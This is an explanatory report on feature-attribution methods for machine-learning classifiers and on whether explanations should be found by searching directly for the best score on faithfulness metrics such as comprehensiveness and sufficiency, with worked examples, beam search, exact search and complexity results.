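# Should feature-attribution methods be built from heuristics or by optimising the metric that scores them?

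## What is a feature attribution, and how is it scored?

A feature attribution gives each feature of an input a number for how much it contributed to a single prediction by a machine-learning model. The features are usually words in a sentence, and pixels or patches of neighbouring pixels in an image. When a classifier labels a film review positive, the attribution might put a high number on "superb" and a number near zero on "the". Attributions usually appear as heatmaps, with the high-scoring words or pixels in a stronger colour, and developers use them to check whether a model has learned something it should not have. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example of a skin-cancer detector that may work by picking up surgical markings on the skin. A heatmap with its strongest colour on the markings could help developers notice this before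 the detector is used in a hospital.

An explainer is a procedure that takes a model and an input and returns an attribution. Researchers usually develop one by choosing a notion of importance, writing a procedure to compute it, scoring the results on a metric, and reporting that the new explainer beats earlier ones. Zhou and Shah call such explainers heuristic because they are designed around a notion of importance and scored on the metric only afterwards.

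### Five explainers

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines feature attribution for a model F that turns an input of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), into an output between 0 and 1. An attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of whatever is in x. The definition leaves "contribution" open, and attribution methods differ in how they define it.

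The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. A word enters a neural network as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, so Zhou and Shah score the word by the length of the gradient over that list. Sundararajan and colleagues show how the gradient can fail as a score, using a network with one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the network's only feature gets a score of zero even though the output is 1.

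Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable network, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is 0.5, so the feature gets full credit, 2 × 0.5 = 1. In general, the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). The baseline could be a black picture for images or an embedding of zeros for text.

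*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. It makes many copies of the input with random words or image patches missing, records the model's output on each copy, and fits a linear model to those outputs, with more weight on the copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

SHAP, introduced in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value from game theory. If features are added one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders. Since n features have n! orders, practical tools estimate the value by regression, sampling or shortcuts for particular kinds of model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several of these.

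Occlusion is the plainest of the five: remove one feature, leave all the others, and take the fall in the output as that feature's importance. Removal means deleting a feature or overwriting it with a stand-in, the reference value, such as a black or blurred pixel. (LIME and SHAP each have an objective of their own built in, though it is not one of the metrics defined below.)

### Why the right answer is not available

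Two explainers can give different answers even when the model is completely known. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. Along that line x₁ is always the smaller value, so the method attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁ and none to x₂. The Shapley value gives each variable one half, because it averages over both orders of changing the variables from baseline to input, and the minimum rises from 0 to 1 only when the second variable changes. Although they were proposing integrated gradients, they concede that preferring one of these results is "somewhat subjective".

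Attribution methods differ widely on real models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features identically.

We cannot settle the matter by checking which attribution is correct, because test data have labels for checking predictions but none for checking explanations. The model's true reasoning is what the explanation is meant to reveal, so anyone who already knew it would not need the explanation. Zhou and Shah call the evaluation of correctness "fundamentally ill-posed" for this reason.

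*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes plausibility, which is agreement with the explanation a person would give, from faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. An attribution can have either without the other. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME put high weights on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. No human annotator would have marked that word as evidence about religion, so a score based on agreement with humans would have penalised the attribution for revealing the classifier's fault.

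*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) illustrates the same difficulty for images with a photograph of a car on a road. If the model labels it "car" partly because of the road, a faithful heatmap will highlight the road, and so will score lower on a test that compares it with a hand-drawn box around the car.

### Scoring by removal

Because researchers had no access to the model's reasoning, they judged attributions by the model's behaviour instead. The common metrics are based on the principle that changing an important feature should have a large effect on the output. The tester removes features in the order the attribution ranks them and computes the score from the model's outputs.

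Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, made this into a general test for image heatmaps, extending an earlier test that flipped binary pixels. They used the heatmap to rank patches of 9 × 9 pixels, then overwrote the patches with random pixel values, starting with the most relevant. After each patch they recorded how far the classifier's output had fallen, and they called the average of these falls the area over the perturbation curve. On 5,040 images from each of three datasets, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, scored best. Gradient heatmaps scored badly, and on one dataset they did worse than a random ordering of the patches.

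Petsiuk and colleagues then introduced two scores, deletion and insertion. For deletion, they blank out an image's pixels from most to least important and plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better because it means the probability fell early. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels in the same order. The score is again the area under the probability curve, but higher is better. The supplementary material for *RISE* gives both procedures step by step, with a fixed number of pixels changed between model queries.

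The text versions come from ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators had marked the passages that support each answer. DeYoung and colleagues defined comprehensiveness as the fall in the output when the explanation's words are missing, and sufficiency as the fall when only those words remain. Averaged over a whole ranking, in the form that Zhou and Shah use, the two look like this. Let f be the output under explanation (say, the probability of the predicted class) and let x have L features. Write D(l) for the input with its l most important features deleted, and K(l) for the input with only its l most important features kept. D(0) and K(L) are the full input, and D(L) and K(0) are empty. Then:

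comprehensiveness = the average of f(x) − f(D(l)) over l = 0, 1, …, L

sufficiency = the average of f(x) − f(K(l)) over l = 0, 1, …, L

Comprehensiveness should be high, since deleting the important words ought to ruin the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, since the important words alone ought to bring the output close to where it was. Zhou and Shah combine the two into a single number, the comp-suff difference:

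Δ = comprehensiveness − sufficiency

The image scores measure nearly the same thing, but they use the value of f rather than its drop from f(x). The deletion score is the area under f(D(l)) plotted against l/L, and the insertion score is the same area for f(K(l)). If we compute these areas as plain averages, the deletion score equals f(x) minus comprehensiveness, and the insertion score equals f(x) minus sufficiency. Since Δ is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, the f(x) terms cancel and Δ equals the insertion score minus the deletion score.

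DeYoung and colleagues wrote that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question, and their results show that the new scores can disagree with human judgement. On film reviews, they ranked words by attention weights, which are numbers a network computes internally when it combines words. This ranking matched the human markings better than LIME's did (0.417 against 0.280, as the area under a precision-recall curve), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). Random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.058.

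Papers differ in two conventions that affect whether their scores can be compared. The first is the sign of sufficiency. A results table in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds sufficiency to comprehensiveness, which makes sense only if higher sufficiency is better, the reverse of the form above. The second is the number of removal steps in the average. DeYoung and colleagues use five cut-offs, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. Samek and colleagues stop after 100 patches, which is 15.7% of the image. For insertion and deletion, *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies go through every pixel but some stop at 3.6, 30 or 50%. This report follows Zhou and Shah in treating lower sufficiency as better and in averaging both comprehensiveness and sufficiency over all L + 1 steps,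 including the one before anything has changed.

### A worked example

Suppose a made-up sentiment classifier outputs the probability that a review is positive. For the three-word review "great superb film", it outputs 0.95, and it gives the same output for "great superb". With only one of the two adjectives, the output is 0.90 for "great" and 0.88 for "superb", with or without "film". For "film" alone or no words, it is 0.50.

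Suppose an explainer ranks the words great, superb, film.

| l | Text left after deleting the top l words | Output | Fall from 0.95 | Text with only the top l words | Output | Gap to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | great superb film | 0.95 | 0 | (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | superb film | 0.88 | 0.07 | great | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | film | 0.50 | 0.45 | great superb | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.45 | great superb film | 0.95 | 0 |

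Comprehensiveness is (0 + 0.07 + 0.45 + 0.45) / 4 = 0.2425. Sufficiency is (0.45 + 0.05 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.125. The difference Δ is 0.1175.

A worse explainer might rank them film, great, superb.

| l | Text left after deleting the top l words | Output | Fall from 0.95 | Text with only the top l words | Output | Gap to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | great superb film | 0.95 | 0 | (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
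| 1 | great superb | 0.95 | 0 | film | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | superb | 0.88 | 0.07 | great film | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3 | (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.45 | great superb film | 0.95 | 0 |

Now comprehensiveness is 0.52 / 4 = 0.13, sufficiency is 0.95 / 4 = 0.2375, and Δ is −0.1075. Δ drops because ranking "film" first wastes a step both when deleting words and when keeping them. The score also depends on which steps are averaged. If the average stopped after the first deletion, the better ranking's comprehensiveness would be 0.035 instead of 0.2425, even with the same model and attribution.

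The averages cover many deletions because deleting a single word reveals little here. Deleting "great" alone lowers the output by 0.07, deleting "superb" alone lowers it by 0.05, and deleting "film" does nothing. Deleting both adjectives together lowers it by 0.45, far more than the 0.12 their separate effects add up to. The two words are redundant, so deleting one has little effect while the other is present. Zhou and Shah describe the same problem with a simpler metric, which records only whether deleting the top-ranked word flips the model's decision. If a sentence contains several synonyms of praise, no single deletion will flip the decision, however good the ranking.

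Redundancy also makes two of the explainers give different values. Occlusion, which deletes one word at a time, gives 0.07, 0.05 and 0 for great, superb and film. The Shapley values are 0.235, 0.215 and 0, because each adjective gets large credit when it is added before the other and small credit when it is added after. They sum to 0.45, the full difference between the output on the review and the output on an empty input. The occlusion values suggest that the adjectives barely matter, while the Shapley values suggest that they account for nearly everything. But both methods rank the words the same way, and the formulas use only the ranking, so both get a Δ of 0.1175.

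### What it means for a feature to be absent

All of these scores need the model's output on inputs with parts missing, so someone has to choose how to represent a missing part. Zhou and Shah delete the word from the sentence, which they describe as popular practice. Others replace it with a placeholder token or an embedding of zeros, or have a second language model fill the gap. LIME greys out image patches. Explainers whose attributions sum to a difference in output require the same choice, and *The Explanation Game* (2019) mentions the empty string as a possible baseline for sentiment classification.

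Petsiuk and colleagues used different reference values for insertion and deletion. For insertion, they restored pixels onto a blurred canvas, because a plain one can create sharp edges that mislead the classifier. An oval region restored onto a plain canvas, for example, may be classified as a balloon. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can usually infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers the deletion score because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion, which in that paper starts from a black canvas, begins far from it.

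The choice can change the score a lot. Suppose the made-up classifier gave 0.80 instead of 0.50 to "film" and to the empty review, two texts that no reviewer would write, and was otherwise unchanged. The ranking great, superb, film would then have a comprehensiveness of 0.0925 and a sufficiency of 0.05. Its Δ would fall from 0.1175 to 0.0425, even though the classifier's output on the actual review would be the same.

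A sentence with half its words deleted, or a photograph with grey holes in it, is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it is unlike the inputs the model was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017, before either *RISE* or ERASER had appeared, that the output may drop because the network was not trained on anything like the altered image, and not because the missing pixels mattered. They could find no empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution from a badly behaved model or an artefact of the alteration, so they turned to axioms. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that deleting words can produce out-of-distribution inputs but delete them anyway, leaving the best method of removal to other work. Knowing how much this distorts the score matters more when someone deliberately optimises the score.

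Most of the field has accepted the scores despite that weakness. Zhou and Shah judge comprehensiveness and sufficiency to be by far the most widely used metrics of their kind. They also noticed that computing comprehensiveness, sufficiency and Δ requires only the model, the input and an attribution. Anyone with access to the classifier can therefore score all six possible rankings of "great superb film" and keep the best. If the score measures the quality of an explanation, we could search directly for the explanation that maximises it.

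## Can the explanation with the best score be found?

For "great superb film", we can search for the best ranking by hand. The six possible rankings score as follows:

| Ranking | Δ |
|---|---|
| great, superb, film | 0.1175 |
| superb, great, film | 0.1075 |
| great, film, superb | 0.01 |
| superb, film, great | −0.01 |
| film, great, superb | −0.1075 |
| film, superb, great | −0.1175 |

The ranking with the best score is the one that occlusion and the Shapley value both gave, so searching finds nothing better here. Longer inputs are harder because explainers give different rankings for them, and there are soon too many possible rankings to list.

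### What it means to solve a metric

Let m(x, e) be the score a metric gives to an attribution e for an input x. We negate sufficiency so that a higher score is always better. Zhou and Shah say that an attribution e* solves the metric if m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible attribution e, meaning every list of L numbers. A metric is solvable if anyone who has the model and the input can define such an e* and search for it.

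Classification accuracy is not solvable in this sense. A classifier does not have the labels its predictions are scored against, so it cannot search for the predictions that will score best. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and Δ use no hidden labels, so an explainer can compute them itself. The definition does not limit how long the search takes or require e* to be a good explanation in any other respect.

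### Occlusion already solves two metrics

Zhou and Shah's first theorem is that occlusion solves two metrics without any search. The first, mentioned earlier, is 1 if deleting the top-ranked word flips the model's decision and 0 otherwise. The second, the deletion rank correlation, is the Spearman rank correlation between the words' attributions and how far the output falls when each word is deleted on its own. It is 1 when both put the words in the same order.

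Occlusion gets the highest possible rank correlation, 1, because its attribution is the list of falls, and a list has a correlation of 1 with itself.

For the decision flip, suppose there are two classes, so the model changes its decision when the probability of the predicted class drops below one half. Occlusion gives the top rank to the word whose deletion lowers that probability the most. If deleting one word can flip the decision, then deleting this word will flip it.

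This argument can fail with more than two classes, although Zhou and Shah state the theorem without restricting the number of classes. Suppose a topic classifier gives a text probabilities of 0.50 for politics, 0.30 for sport and 0.20 for business. Deleting "minister" changes these to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and deleting "budget" changes them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Occlusion ranks "minister" first, because deleting it lowers the probability of politics by 0.10 rather than 0.05. But only deleting "budget" changes the predicted class, from politics to sport. This is easy to fix by applying occlusion to the predicted class's lead over the next most probable class instead of to its probability.

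Zhou and Shah's experiments use two classes, so the theorem holds there. Occlusion flipped the decision on 26.4% of their test sentences. Since no attribution can do better, no single deletion would have changed the decision on the other 73.6%. The metric therefore gives every attribution a score of zero on those sentences.

If either metric correctly measures how good an explanation is, there is no reason to use any explainer except occlusion. Few people would accept that conclusion, and Zhou and Shah acknowledge that the metrics themselves may be flawed. They then ask the same question about Δ, which none of the five heuristic explainers was designed to solve.

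### What makes Δ searchable

A metric is value-agnostic if it depends only on how an attribution ranks the features. A three-word review has infinitely many possible attributions but only six possible rankings. In general, a value-agnostic metric takes at most L! different values on an input with L features, so a best value always exists, and every attribution that ranks the features in the best order achieves it.

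A metric is additive if it is a sum with one term per step, where the term for step l depends only on the l top-ranked features. A search can then compute a running total for an unfinished ranking and use it to decide whether to finish that ranking. Taken literally, the definition excludes nothing, because the last term may depend on the complete ranking and could contain the whole score. In practice, the early terms have to be informative, as they are for Δ. Zhou and Shah prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and Δ are all value-agnostic and additive. For value-agnostic metrics without useful running totals, they suggest simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a complete ranking and sometimes accepts one that worsens the score. For metrics that depend on the attribution's actual numbers, they suggest gradient descent.

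Δ also has a simpler form that Zhou and Shah do not use. The derivation, and what follows from it about exact search, are this report's own. Write F(S) for the model's output when only the features in a set S remain, and let Sₗ be the l top-ranked features. Keeping the top l features gives F(Sₗ), and deleting them gives F(the rest). When we subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness, the output on the full input cancels at every step, which leaves:

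Δ = the average of g(Sₗ) over l = 0, 1, …, L, where g(S) = F(S) − F(all features except S)

In the film review, g(great) = 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 and g(great, superb) = 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. The terms for the empty set and the full set are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The ranking great, superb, film therefore scores (0.02 + 0.45) / 4 = 0.1175, as before.

Swapping a set with its complement changes the sign of g, so reversing a ranking changes the sign of Δ, as the six scores above illustrate. The average Δ over all rankings is therefore exactly zero, for any model and any input. A ranking chosen at random should get about 0, which makes 0 a natural reference point for the score.

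### Beam search, step by step

Zhou and Shah search for the best ranking from the top down, keeping at most B candidates, where B is the beam size.

1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Try each feature in first place and compute the running total. This takes two model calls per feature, one with only that feature kept and one with only that feature deleted.
3. Keep the B candidates with the highest totals.
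4. Extend each of these with every feature it does not yet contain, add the new term to its total, and again keep the best B of all the extensions.
5. When every feature has a place, return the ranking with the highest total.

The feature in first place gets the value L, the next gets L − 1, and so on down to 1. For a 19-word sentence, a search with one beam examines 19 + 18 + … + 1 = 190 extensions and needs 380 model calls. With 100 beams it needs about 31,000 calls, or fewer if the program reuses stored outputs.

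A search with one beam is greedy: it takes the best-looking feature at every step and never reconsiders. Four features are enough to mislead it. Suppose g is 0.3 for a, 0.2 for b, and 0 for c and for d. For pairs, let g be 0.5 for b and c together, −0.5 for a and d together, and 0 for the other four. The values for three features follow from the sign rule: g(a, b, c) is minus g(d), for instance, and so is 0. Here are the candidates kept at each step, with their running totals (leaving out the empty and full sets, which cancel):

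| Step | With one beam | With two beams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a (0.3) | a (0.3); b (0.2) |
| 2 | a, b (0.3) | b, c (0.7); a, b (0.3) |
| 3 | a, b, c (0.3) | b, c, a (0.7); b, c, d (0.4) |
| 4 | a, b, c, d (0.3) | b, c, a, d (0.7); b, c, d, a (0.4) |

Greedy search picks a first because it is the best single feature, so it never tries b and c together without a. This can happen when features work as a pair, like the two words of an idiom. (At step 2, the ranking a, c ties with a, b, but choosing it leads to the same total.) Dividing the totals by the five steps in the average gives a Δ of 0.06 for the greedy ranking and 0.14 for the best possible ranking, b, c, a, d. A beam of two is enough here because it keeps b after the first step. If more features scored slightly better than b on their own, a beam of two would drop b as well, and the same can happen with a beam of any fixed size.

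The beam can also waste places on different orderings of the same words. With two beams on "great superb film", the candidates after two steps are "great, superb" and "superb, great". Every later term will be the same for both, so the one with the worse score can never overtake the other. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) used an earlier beam search to look for small sets of features that support a prediction. It avoided this problem because it kept the best sets of each size rather than the best orderings.

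### Giving the features a sign

After the search, every feature has a positive value, including words that count against the prediction. Zhou and Shah therefore subtract the same constant from every value, chosen so that as many features as possible have the same sign as their occlusion value. This keeps the features in the same order, so Δ does not change.

Zhou and Shah show the result for the sentence "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness." It has 11 features, counting punctuation, and the constant is 1.5, so the values run from 9.5 down to −0.5. "Beautiful" has the highest value, 9.5, followed by "triumph" with 8.5. "Darkness" is the only feature with a negative value, −0.5.

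The values look more precise than they are, because they reflect only the order of the words. "Its" has a value of 7.5, close behind "triumph", because it came third, but it could matter nearly as much as "triumph" or hardly at all. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that their explainer produces rankings and not amounts, but reply that researchers have not studied the usefulness of the amounts much and that popular metrics rarely account for them. A ranking is probably enough for someone who only wants to know which words to look at first. A heatmap coloured by these values could still mislead, because the colours would fade evenly from one word to the next whatever the model's outputs were.

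### What exact search costs

Zhou and Shah's test sentences have 19 words on average, "making the exhaustive search impossible". That is right if exhaustive search means listing every ranking of the words, since 19! is about 1.2 × 10^17. But g depends on which features are in a set, not their order, so an exact search can instead go through the sets, of which a 19-word sentence has 2^19 = 524,288.

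The method is dynamic programming, which solves small cases first and builds larger ones from the stored answers. First run the model once on every subset of the words, which gives g for every set. Then let best(S) be the highest running total of any ranking that has placed exactly the features in S. One of those features came last, so:

best(S) = g(S) + the largest value of best(S without i), over all features i in S

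For the set {great, superb}, the last word is either "superb", following a total of 0.02 for "great", or "great", following a total of −0.02 for "superb". The better total is 0.02 + 0.45 = 0.47. The program stores that total and its last word, and discards the worse order. After it has filled in every set from smallest to largest, it has the best total for the full sentence and can recover the ranking by tracing the stored last words backwards. For 19 words, this takes about five million comparisons of stored numbers, which is negligible work compared with the model calls.

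Exact search at the average sentence length needs about 17 times as many model calls as a search with 100 beams. If each call took as long as in Zhou and Shah's timings below, exact search would take about a minute. But the number of sets doubles with each extra word and passes a billion at 30 words, so beam search is still needed for long sentences. For short ones, we can find the true optimum and check how close beam search comes to it. Zhou and Shah did not make that comparison.

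For very short inputs, exact search takes less computation than beam search. One of Zhou and Shah's demonstrations uses beam search with 50 beams to explain a review by scoring its seven sentences. Those sentences have only 128 subsets to evaluate, whereas the beam search evaluates about 1,500 inputs unless it reuses earlier outputs.

### How well the search scored

Zhou and Shah ran their tests in 2022 on RoBERTa, a language model that others had trained to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. They left out sentences that human raters had scored as close to neutral. With 100 beams, the averages over the test set were:

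| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The random ranking's Δ is close to zero, as the sign rule predicts. Occlusion found the best ranking of the three-word review but does much worse than LIME on real sentences, perhaps because it underrates words that convey the same thing. The beam search beats LIME by 0.058 on comprehensiveness but by only 0.013 on sufficiency, where LIME was already doing well.

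Because the beam search scores best on both parts of Δ, Zhou and Shah suggest that one explanation could be optimally comprehensive and optimally sufficient at once. The table shows only that one ranking can beat five heuristic explainers on both measures, because a search aimed at comprehensiveness alone might have scored above 0.740.

The search was also fast. On a single consumer graphics card, it took 4.37 seconds per explanation with 100 beams, against 4.75 seconds for LIME, the best heuristic explainer. With one beam, which makes the search greedy, it took 0.38 seconds, less than a tenth of LIME's time, and its Δ of 0.697 was still above LIME's 0.649. LIME's time depends on how many altered copies of the sentence it makes, so the time comparison holds only for the settings that Zhou and Shah used.

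These results show that searching for a high Δ is practical for this classifier and sentences of this length. A high Δ is expected from an explainer that searches for one, so it isn't evidence that the explanations are better in any other way. Zhou and Shah tested that separately.

### How close the beam gets to the optimum

Across six beam sizes from 1 to 100, Δ rose from 0.697 to 0.711, 0.714, 0.716, 0.719 and 0.720. Zhou and Shah call the improvement beyond 10 beams meagre. The levelling-off suggests that little remains to be gained but doesn't prove it, since a wider beam can keep missing the same kind of ranking.

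*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) studies a different kind of explanation, logical formulas such as "(cat or car) and white" that describe where in an image a neuron is active. Researchers had been finding these formulas by beam search, without knowing how often it missed the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin built a search that guarantees the best formula, and found that 10–40% of the earlier explanations were suboptimal when the concepts overlapped. The percentages do not carry over to Δ, because the earlier work used small beams and a different score, but a beam search on Δ could also miss the optimum without anyone knowing how often.

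Random search is another useful comparison, but Zhou and Shah's random baseline is a single random ranking, not the best of many. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, had already searched directly for explanations with good comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using two language models and six text datasets. They compared their searches with LIME, integrated gradients and other methods, giving each the same computing budget. Only their parallel local search, which improves many candidates at once through small changes, consistently beat random search. It beat the second-best method by up to 17 percentage points on comprehensiveness and 5.4 on sufficiency.

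Their task was somewhat easier because they looked for a separate set of words at each size (5, 10, 20 and 50% of the text), whereas in a ranking the larger sets must contain the smaller ones. But their results make it plausible that even a crude search, given as many model calls as LIME uses, would beat some heuristic explainers on Δ. Some of the beam search's advantage may therefore come from searching at all rather than from using a beam.

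### What the hardness results imply

A closely related problem is to find the smallest set of features that is enough to fix a prediction. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied a version of this problem for classifiers whose features are all 0 or 1. A sufficient reason is a set of the input's features that guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take. The problem is to decide whether an input has a sufficient reason with at most k features.

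An efficient algorithm exists for a perceptron, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold. The problem is NP-complete for decision trees, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most experts believe none exists. For neural networks with several layers, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which experts believe is harder still. Even checking a single candidate set is hard for a network, because the features outside the set can take so many combinations of values.

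*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) relaxed the guarantee, requiring only that the decision stay the same with probability at least δ when the features outside the set take random values. Finding a small set is still extremely hard (NP^PP-complete for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1). The paper traces the difficulty to two tasks, choosing a set and checking it. Random sampling makes checking manageable in practice, but choosing stays hard, because unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set close to the smallest size.

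Checking Δ for any set takes a single model call, because removal happens in one fixed way. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, study this simpler case, where every removed feature takes one fixed reference value. Even then, the problem is NP-complete and the smallest size is hard to approximate. They add that such limits do not directly apply to the running time of heuristic searches.

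None of these theorems covers Δ, which scores a complete ranking and uses the model's output rather than its decision, but a short argument, again this report's own, extends the hardness to it. Given a logical formula, we can build a network with two features for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", plus one marker feature. The network outputs 1 if the features present include the marker and exactly one of each pair, and those choices make the formula true. It outputs 0 for every other partial input. The best total of g is then 1 if some choice makes the formula true, and 0 if none does. A fast method of solving Δ exactly for every network would therefore decide whether any given logical formula can be made true, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

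Greedy search has guarantees for some hard problems of this kind, but they depend on properties such as monotonicity (adding a feature never lowers a set's value) and submodularity (a feature adds less the more features the set already has). Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, proved that the value functions for sufficient sets lack both properties when the explanation concerns a single prediction. They also showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest, even with a single reference point. Averaging over all inputs to find which features matter to the model in general restores monotonicity, and greedy search then reliably finds a set from which no feature can be dropped. This result does not apply to attributions, because each one explains a single prediction.

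All these results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that always works, but beam search could still do very well on nearly every film review. The approximation results also concern the size of a set rather than Δ, so a ranking could be far from optimal in that sense while its Δ is only 0.01 below the best. A high Δ from beam search therefore comes with no proof that it is the best possible. Only the exact method can provide that proof, and only for short inputs.

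### Keeping the number of features small

Zhou and Shah released the search as a Python package, solvex. The user supplies a function that returns the model's outputs, and chooses what counts as a feature and how to remove it. Features can be words or sentences in text, columns in tables, and grid squares or irregular patches of similar pixels in images. The package overwrites a removed patch with the average colour of the image, the average colour of the patch, or a fixed colour.

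One of Zhou and Shah's examples is a photograph of a dog and a cat, divided into a 5-by-5 grid. The image classifier ResNet-50 gives "Border collie" a probability of 15.9% and "Egyptian cat" 1.0%. In the explanation for the collie, most squares on the dog have high values, but so does the square with the cat's feet. Zhou and Shah guess that the model mistakes the feet for a dog's. In the explanation for the cat, the squares on the dog are strongly negative, because covering them would raise the cat's probability.

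Twenty-five squares are few enough for a beam search, but they are coarse. An image at the common input size of 224 × 224 has 50,176 pixels, and ranking them one by one would take about 2.5 billion model calls, even with a single beam.

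## How is the score optimised for images with thousands of pixels?

Gradient descent is the usual way to optimise thousands of numbers at once. It calculates how a tiny change in each number would affect the score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve it. Gradient descent does not work on insertion, deletion or Δ, because these depend only on the order of the pixels. If one pixel has a value of 0.71 and another has 0.70, raising the second to 0.705 changes neither the order nor the score. Raising it to 0.72 swaps the two pixels, and the score jumps. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist, so it cannot be used to decide which pixels to raise.

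Beam search needs no gradient, but 50,176 pixels are far too many for it. Researchers have either ranked a few dozen or a few hundred patches instead of individual pixels, or replaced the sorting step with an approximation that has a useful gradient.

### Masks came before rankings

Earlier methods avoided sorting by optimising a single region. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) and *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) searched each image for the smallest region with the greatest influence on the output. The region is a mask that gives each pixel a value between 0 (fully replaced) and 1 (fully kept). The model's output changes smoothly with the mask, so gradient descent can optimise it. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal,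 2017) trained a network to predict a mask, which avoids a new search for every image.

A mask separates the pixels that matter from those that do not, but the insertion and deletion metrics require a ranking of all the pixels. A mask that selects 10% of an image does not show which pixels to keep if only 2% may stay, or which to add if 30% may.

### Ordering the patches of one image

Vision transformers are image classifiers that cut the picture into a grid of square patches and process each patch as a unit. A common version, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, few enough to rank by search. Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, do this in two stages:

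1. Start from a blurred copy of the image. Restore whichever patch raises the probability of the predicted class the most, and repeat until the probability reaches 90% of its original value. These patches take the top places in the ranking, in the order they were restored.
2. Start again from a black image and restore whichever remaining patch gives the lowest probability, over and over. The patches chosen first are the least important, so they fill the ranking from the bottom up.

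The second stage works backwards because blanking one patch of an intact image often changes nothing, just as deleting "great" changed little while "superb" was still there. Over 100 images, the first stage needed 48 of the 196 patches on average. For a model with larger patches, it needed 6.5 of 49.

Trying every remaining patch at every step would take 19,306 trials for 196 patches. To save time, Walker and colleagues first rank the patches with Bi-Attn, a heuristic explainer based on the transformer's attention weights and gradients. At each step they try only the 28 highest-ranked patches that remain, which limits the total to about 5,500 trials. The optimiser therefore relies on a heuristic for its starting point. If Bi-Attn ranks an important patch far too low, the search may not try it until it has already placed many others.

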